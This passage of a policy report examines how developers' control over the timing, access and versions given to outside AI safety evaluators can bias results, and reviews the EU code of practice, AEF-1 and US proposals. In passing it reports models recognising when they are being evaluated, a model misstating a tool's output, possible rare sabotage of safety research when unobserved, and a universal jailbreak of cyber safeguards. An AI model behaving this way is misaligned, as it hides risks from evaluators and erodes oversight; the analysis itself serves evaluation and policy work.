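The testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is another example of how limited access can hide a problem. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its interactions with UK AISI, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A tester who could only count these remarks would conclude that evaluation awareness had fallen by four-fifths. But when UK AISI showed the model two conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. Anthropic, which could study the model's internal workings, found high rates of awareness that the model didn't put into words. UK AISI lacked that access, but its second test partly made up for it.

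Limited access can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of Anthropic's investigations, a tool gave the model 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The right answer was 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. From the transcript alone, the model appeared to have lied. Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had overridden the tool's. The model probably hadn't set out to deceive, although its activations afterwards suggested that it recognised the claim as misleading. An outside tester who couldn't see the activations might have reported deliberate deception.

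Whether missed dangers or false alarms matter more depends on how common each is. Let *p* be the share of models that have some danger, *m* the chance that evaluators miss it, and *f* the chance that they report it in a harmless model. Evaluations make models as a group look safer than they are if

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*

In the earlier example with poor terms, 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous and evaluators missed 157 of them. To offset these misses, evaluators would have to wrongly flag 157 of the 800 harmless models as dangerous, a false alarm rate of about 20%. If only 20 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, evaluators would miss about 16, and a false alarm rate of 1.6% would be enough to offset them. So when dangers are rare, poor terms could easily make models look worse on average than they are.

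False alarms are much more likely to be corrected than missed dangers. A developer accused of selling a deceptive model has a strong reason to investigate and all the access it needs, but nobody investigates a danger that no one has reported. This is the best reason to expect uncorrected errors to favour the developer.

### What developers gain and lose

Developers lose a lot when testers miss a danger. The Hugging Face break-in caused public alarm about OpenAI, whereas SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra let the company fix a fault before release. Tight terms also often have innocent explanations, such as training that runs late or staff who are too busy preparing the launch to help an evaluator. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details about computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

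A developer's motive for limiting an evaluation doesn't change how the limit affects the findings. Suppose one developer gives evaluators five days because it fears what they would find in ten, and another gives five days because its training run finished late. An evaluator who needs eight days to find a particular danger will miss it at both companies.

A developer with good intentions can also choose too little testing, because it pays for the delay while other people bear much of the harm. In an invented example, another week of testing would cost the developer $50 million in delayed sales and have a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The expected benefit of the extra week is $20 million for the developer and $220 million for society as a whole. The developer would therefore expect to lose money by waiting, even though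 the expected benefit to society is more than four times the cost.

Developers' responses to terms proposed by others are one source of evidence about what they prefer. The second draft of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in December 2024, called on developers to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), an industry submission, objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It proposed that the code recognise outside research, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and other approaches that come after release and don't need such access.

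The two-page submission doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobby register identifies it as Microsoft's German subsidiary, which registered the document, in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). The subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft develops its own models and had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

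Microsoft's objection to "non-restrictive" access was reasonable, since a company can't safely give its model weights to everyone who asks. Its objection to sufficient time and computing budgets is harder to defend, because these reveal almost nothing about how a model works. Bug bounties are useful, but they find flaws in a product customers already have. The submission is good evidence that one large company preferred to keep control of the terms, but it doesn't show that Microsoft wanted evaluators to miss anything.

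Other companies objected on different grounds. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), the technology trade association CCIA complained that EU legislators had already rejected mandatory third-party assessment while negotiating the AI Act. That complaint about procedure could be fair even if the assessments were a good idea. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting.

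### Government institutes and the GPT-5.5 dispute

Developers don't pay government institutes, but the institutes depend on them for early access, which could also bias what is found. UK AISI had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic let it choose which behaviours to study. The institute found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that it had tried few scenarios and that a model might sabotage work extremely rarely or only when confident of not being caught.

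The institute's access also varies between developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The institute could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5, so it could find evidence against Anthropic's models of a kind it could not find against GPT-5. If readers compare the models without allowing for this, they penalise the more open developer.

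In April 2026, the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how little power a government institute has over a model's release. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports in the system card that it then updated the safeguards several times, but that "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented UK AISI from checking the final setup. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying partly on red-teaming campaigns with outside experts. It reported that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns.

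In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. UK AISI considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, but OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI monitored users and banned suspicious accounts. He objected that a private company could make the final decision about a risk to national security.

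Hashim is right that OpenAI's campaigns were no substitute for UK AISI's check. Blocking the attacks one group of testers has found doesn't show that another group won't find new ones. A recheck also didn't have to take long. Even if the stronger safeguards had taken ten times as much work to break, or 60 hours, five experts could have done that work in a day and a half once OpenAI had fixed the configuration.

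But the case only partly supports the argument for bias. UK AISI did find the weakness, OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, and OpenAI disclosed that the final check had not happened. Two months later, OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That probably made the safeguards stronger, though OpenAI was still testing its own product.

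### How much weight readers give a clean result

The argument that developer control biases findings also depends on how readers interpret the results. If every reader correctly allowed for the limits of the testing when an evaluation found no problems, poor terms would make evaluations less informative but would not make models look safer than they are.

Journalists who cover AI often pass on the warnings, as they did with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) told NPR's general audience that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, warns in its title against trusting an evaluation just because outsiders carried it out.

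These reports concern striking failures or the field as a whole, so they don't show how readers treat an ordinary clean result. An evaluation that reaches no conclusion is easy to miss. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Apollo's inability to assess Claude Opus 4.6 appeared as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. The criticism is fair about how little attention the episode got, but less fair to Anthropic, which gave the episode its own section in the system card and called the results inconclusive.

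Governments don't seem to treat pre-release testing as automatic clearance. Before the launch, OpenAI showed US officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. At the government's request, it then began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. However, the officials had private information that most readers don't have.

We know least about customers. A company choosing an AI model might see a well-known evaluator's name in the system card and stop asking questions, or it might care only about price. To find out, researchers could give one group of purchasing managers a clean result with its caveats and another group the same result without them, then ask both how likely the model is to have a serious fault. Similar answers would suggest that the caveats had little effect on the managers' judgment.

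When the terms are as poor as in the earlier example, it is safer to ignore a clean result than to trust it completely. The result in that example should lower a reader's belief in a danger from 20% to 16%. A reader who ignores it stays at 20%, which is four percentage points too high, while one who takes it as proof of safety drops to 0%, which is 16 points too low.

### Models tested before and after release

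The best test of whether developer control biases findings would be for the same evaluator to test the same model twice, once on the developer's terms and once freely after release. METR's list of model evaluations contains no such pair. Of its 15 evaluations, 12 were done in partnership with developers and three had no company involvement. Those three all cover Chinese models, none of which appears among the partnerships.

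Comparing many models with different testing windows doesn't work well either. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, includes only models with a published access time, and miclchen warns that these may not be representative.

Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the closest available cases. UK AISI tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. After the release, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

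METR was much more critical of the argument about automated AI research, in the review that found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The later work therefore found a weak argument outside the scope of the pre-release tests by Apollo and UK AISI, but no dangerous ability that those tests had missed.

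Several things confound the comparison between METR's and UK AISI's findings. METR reviewed documents while UK AISI tested a model, so their findings may differ because of scope rather than time. METR also had weeks more to work and could learn from what others had already published. It still depended on Anthropic for the unredacted material, so the developer retained some control over the later work. Releasing a model removes the deadline, but it doesn't give outsiders the chain of thought or a version without safeguards. GPT-5 was already public when UK AISI tested it for the case study, but the institute still couldn't read its full reasoning.

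GPT-6 Astra failed Irregular's hardest challenges but later broke into UK AISI's hardest network. The targets were different, so the two results are hard to compare. OpenAI had also already warned of the model's hacking ability, so the later result mostly confirmed a known danger.

The public version of OpenAI's o3, tested later, scored well below the preview that OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to test on its puzzles. In this case, developer control made the model look more capable, which a company would want from a puzzle benchmark but not from a test of hacking. Since the two versions were different models, this is only a hint that the direction of the bias depends on what the developer hopes to show.

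None of these cases includes a danger that evaluators ruled out before release and then found by repeating the same test on better terms. The cases support the claim that developers' terms leave gaps in testing, but they don't show how often evaluators miss a real danger as a result. METR or UK AISI could begin to measure this by repeating its pre-release tests on each public model, with another month and any access it had lacked, and publishing both sets of results. This would take a long time, because even if ten models in a row showed no missed danger, the true rate could still be as high as 26% per model.

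## Minimum terms set by someone other than the developer

If developers' terms leave gaps in testing, one remedy is to let someone else set some of the terms. A minimum term is a minimum requirement for the testing window, version, affordances or scope that the developer can't lower alone. For example, a regulator could enforce a rule that evaluators get at least 20 days. Requiring "enough time" would not set a minimum if the developer decides how much is enough.

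### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025), the part of the code on these risks, covers testing time, model versions, access and scope, some much more precisely than others.

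Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. An example is weaker than a fixed minimum because a developer that gives ten days can argue that ten were appropriate for its model, leaving the Commission to dispute it.

Access must be "adequate". Where appropriate, it includes activations, gradients, output probabilities, the chain of thought and a helpful-only version, as well as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Evaluators must also get a computing budget that allows long runs and repeats, and engineering help to fix bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The list includes items from the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but a developer can decide that some, such as gradients, aren't appropriate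 for a particular test.

The glossary's definition of "appropriate" is partly circular, because a measure can qualify by following best practice, which is what the providers of these models accept as best. If most developers gave evaluators a week, a developer could cite that custom to defend doing the same. The code is stricter about elicitation, which must be at least state of the art and match what the relevant malicious users could achieve.

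The code doesn't require outsiders to test the exact release candidate. Its rules on versions mainly cover updates. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can undermine the developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to redo its assessment before customers get the new version. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate", and it is the first to judge which parts those are.

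Scope is where the code comes closest to a real floor. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Independent external evaluators must test for each of these systemic risks unless an exemption applies. Outside evaluators of recent models have worked mostly on the first three, so the rule could lead developers to commission tests they would not otherwise have chosen. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example to consider.

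The minimum scope doesn't apply at every stage of development. The full assessment is required only before a model goes on the market. Developers must run lighter tests earlier, but these needn't meet the appendix's standards or involve outsiders. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued six months earlier that unreleased models shouldn't be treated as safe, since someone might steal even stored weights. A developer could follow the code and still use a new model internally for months before any outsider tested it.

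### The exemptions for similar models and missing evaluators

A developer needs no external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, unless the gain is negligible, or is small and doesn't materially add to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

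The exemption saves evaluators from retesting models that have barely changed, but the word "known" weakens it. If further training makes a model more likely to deceive without changing its benchmark scores, the developer won't know unless someone looks for the deception, and the exemption removes the outsiders who might have looked.

Small changes could also add up. If each of ten updates raised a model's ability by 2% and the developer compared each version only with the one before, the final version would be about 22% more capable than the original, though no single update would look important. One reading of the code prevents this, since a reference model must have completed the full process and an exempted model has skipped part of it, but the wording is ambiguous. A rule that developers must compare every new version with the last one outsiders tested would remove the ambiguity.

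The other exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it may go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

This exemption is necessary because there are so few evaluators. But it also means that developers could benefit from offering poor terms, since a call with little money, poor access and a strict confidentiality agreement would attract few applicants. The experts who drafted the chapter expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Many developers could then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator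 was free. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these duties, has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### What the AI Office sees, and when

Developers have to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must describe the access and resources that external evaluators received, or the evaluators can send this information themselves. If there were no external evaluators, the developer has to explain which exemption applied. The AI Office can therefore learn about a short testing window or a small budget even if the system card leaves it out, but the public gets at most a summary of the report.

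A developer acting in good faith may send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one immediately. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it needn't describe the evaluators' access. Customers might therefore have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office learns that evaluators had three days to test it.

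The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, and four months is too short to show how strictly it interprets "adequate". In September, METR had ten business days to test each of two Anthropic models, so the 20-day figure has not become a minimum for every outside test. Anthropic has signed the code, but the shorter windows don't prove a breach, because other evaluators may have had longer and Anthropic may have given the AI Office good reasons for allowing less time.

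The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and further technical means, including source code. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) explained that draft rules would extend this access to model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. No evaluator in OpenAI's pilots has been promised this much access. But these evaluations take skilled staff, and the code's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

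After a model's release, the code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The code's firmest numerical limit is that developers can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts required written approval for publication and set no such limit. If developers comply with the code, METR or UK AISI could repeat a pre-release test with most of the access it had before.

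### AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum's report

Evaluators have written their own standard. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In a passage miclchen quotes, AEF-1 states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to assess substantially novel systems. The words "often" and "substantially novel" leave room for shorter windows. An evaluator can cite the figure in negotiations or turn down work that offers less time, but can't compel a developer to agree.

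The standard also covers independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its questions are too narrow. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No", which was literally correct, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

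Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence current work. An evaluator worried about losing future access may accept a testing period that meets the checklist but is too short for the job, and it is often the only outsider who knows whether its access was good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published a month after the EU code, says it records member developers' current and emerging practices and doesn't prescribe standards. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also need outside assessors to apply their own methods.

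That is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, but it depends on the developer's estimate of how close the model is to the threshold, which an outside test should check. The report acknowledges that an assessor who repeats a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tie the strength of an auditor's conclusions to the terms of the evaluation, such as testing time and access. For example, an auditor with a few weeks and API access can draw only limited conclusions.

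| Level | Time | Access | Scope | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints through an API, chain of thought, filters on or off | One system and the decisions about it | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practice | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
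| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including attempts to deceive auditors | Several million dollars a year |

At level 2, auditors must confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, for instance by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' behaviour.

Each level comes with a list of what it can't detect. Level 1 can miss deliberate concealment and abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. One suitable conclusion at that level is that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This wording includes the time and access, so the finding would be hard to quote without its main caveat.

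METR had ten business days with an Anthropic model, which is at or below the bottom of level 1 on time. Apollo's four-month OpenAI pilot is long enough for level 2, but if Apollo can see only one part of one model's training, its access to the rest is far below that level. A company could advertise such a project by its length, so the overall level should depend on the weakest of the four terms.

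The levels are voluntary, so a developer can choose its own until a government, insurer or large customer requires a particular one. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also suggests that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, and that a new body supervise the auditors.

### American commitments, bills and waiting periods

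American proposals have dealt more with who should check AI companies than with how much time or access the evaluators should get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and the industry's own plans. Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, however little time or access the auditor gets.

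Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law, but each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a regulator could demand more testing time by withholding approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could set a minimum level of access, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to examine.

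A waiting period sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days (roughly 43 to 64 business days) before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is at least twice as long as the EU's example. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days (ten business days) before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic can end this trial at any time, so it is not a minimum term.

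These waits have the advantage of covering internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. If a rule delays only the release, the company can spend those weeks using the model to build its successor, and the public will know less about the most advanced models. The research model in the Hugging Face break-in was never released publicly, so a wait before release would not have affected it.

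A 90-day waiting period creates a minimum testing window for outside evaluators only if the rule also gives them access from the first day. Otherwise, a developer could spend the whole period on its own work and let an evaluator in only for the last five days.

The length of the wait also depends on when it starts. A proposal from November 2026 would start the wait when the developer files a checkpoint's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer then couldn't count days from an early version towards the wait for a later one.

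### When the version changes during the window

The amount of testing time a developer is credited with depends on how the days are counted, as the GPT-5 evaluation shows. In miclchen's timeline, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 business days later. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI would be credited with the full 20 days under a rule that counts from first access to release, but with fewer under one that counts working time on the final version.

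METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and what turned out to be the final one on 7 November. It had preliminary findings by 14 November, nine business days from the first checkpoint but only six from the final one.

A fingerprint would make the second count easy to check, but a strict version of the rule would penalize developers for fixing faults. Suppose a 20-business-day clock restarts after every change, and a developer finds a fault on day 15 of three successive windows and retrains the model each time. The release would come after 65 business days instead of 20. A developer facing that delay might leave a minor fault alone, or stop looking for faults after the first week.

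The fingerprint covers only the weights, so it also would not have shown OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals if the company made the fix without retraining the model.

A better rule would require a long testing window overall and a shorter one on the release candidate. For example, evaluators might get 20 business days, including at least the last seven on the exact version and configuration the public will use. They could do their setup in the earlier days. If the developer made a small fix to the release candidate, only the seven-day period would restart.

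### A long window with a small token budget

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator the full 20 days but only a billion tokens. The evaluator would use up the tokens in the first few days. At 32 million tokens per attempt, the budget METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a billion tokens allows 31 attempts. If none of them shows some dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be about 9%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, where UK AISI found that performance on its simulated networks was still rising, the evaluator gets only ten attempts. If none of those shows the behaviour, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

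A fixed minimum number of tokens would soon be out of date, since newer models can make use of larger budgets. The EU code's elicitation rule offers a better measure. If evaluators must match what a relevant malicious user could do, and a criminal group could plausibly spend $50,000 on a cyberattack, the evaluator needs enough tokens to try attacks of that size several times. A simpler rule would give outside evaluators at least as many tokens per attempt as the developer used in its own tests. Either rule would also need a rate limit high enough for evaluators to use the full budget in the time they have.

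### A minor update treated as a new model

Minimum terms that apply to every new version can waste evaluators' time. Suppose six developers each release ten versions a year, and each version needs a 20-day outside test for each of the EU's four named risks. A team that runs one test at a time, without breaks, can do about 12 or 13 a year, so the 240 tests would occupy 19 or 20 teams. With five people each, that is nearly 100 people, a large share of the few hundred who do this work. Many of them would be testing models that differ from the previous version only in speed or tone.

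The EU code's exemption for similarly safe models avoids this waste but lets the developer decide first whether an update is minor. UK AISI lists more concrete triggers for new tests, such as added tools. An evaluator or regulator can more easily verify that a developer has added web search than that a change in risk is immaterial. A list of triggers will still miss changes that nobody expected to matter. A quick set of tests that evaluators choose and keep secret, run on every update, could catch some of these changes and show whether the full 20 days are necessary.

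These rules all measure something easy to count, such as days or versions, as a stand-in for the chance of finding a danger. Vaguer words like "adequate" fit more situations, but the developer gets to interpret them first. Access is especially hard to specify because, as Charnock and colleagues point out about embedded assessments, it may be difficult to anticipate everything an evaluator will need. A fixed list should therefore come with a right to request more and a deadline for the developer's answer.

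Regulators could also ask the evaluator to state in writing whether its time, version, access and budget were enough to support its conclusions. The EU code already lets developers rely on evaluators' assurances about their own staffing. Extending these assurances to the other terms would make it harder for a developer to meet a numerical minimum with a useless test. The evaluator would need some protection if it said the terms were inadequate.

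| Instrument | Terms it addresses | How precisely | Who enforces it | Main escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Time, affordances and scope; version through updates | 20 business days as an example; "adequate" access; four named risks | The Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act | The model counts as similarly safe, or no qualified evaluator is available |
| AEF-1 | Time, along with independence | 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems | Evaluators, by disclosing or declining | Developers needn't agree to it |
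| Frontier Model Forum report | Time and depth, as a description of practice | No prescribed standard | Nobody | The developer judges what each model needs |
| AI Assurance Levels | All four | A duration and a list of access for each level | Nobody yet | The company picks the level |
| White House Accord | None directly | A deadline for hiring auditors | The companies, voluntarily | The auditor's terms remain open |
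| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Affordances | Government evaluators inside companies | A proposed federal regulator | Not law |
| Amodei's proposed wait | Time before a model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days | Proposed legislation | Waiting alone gives outsiders no access |
| Anthropic's trial | Time before use in capabilities research | 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic can end it |
| Fingerprint clock (proposal) | Time and version | Exact for the weights | Whoever receives the filing | Filters, tools and prompts can change unnoticed |
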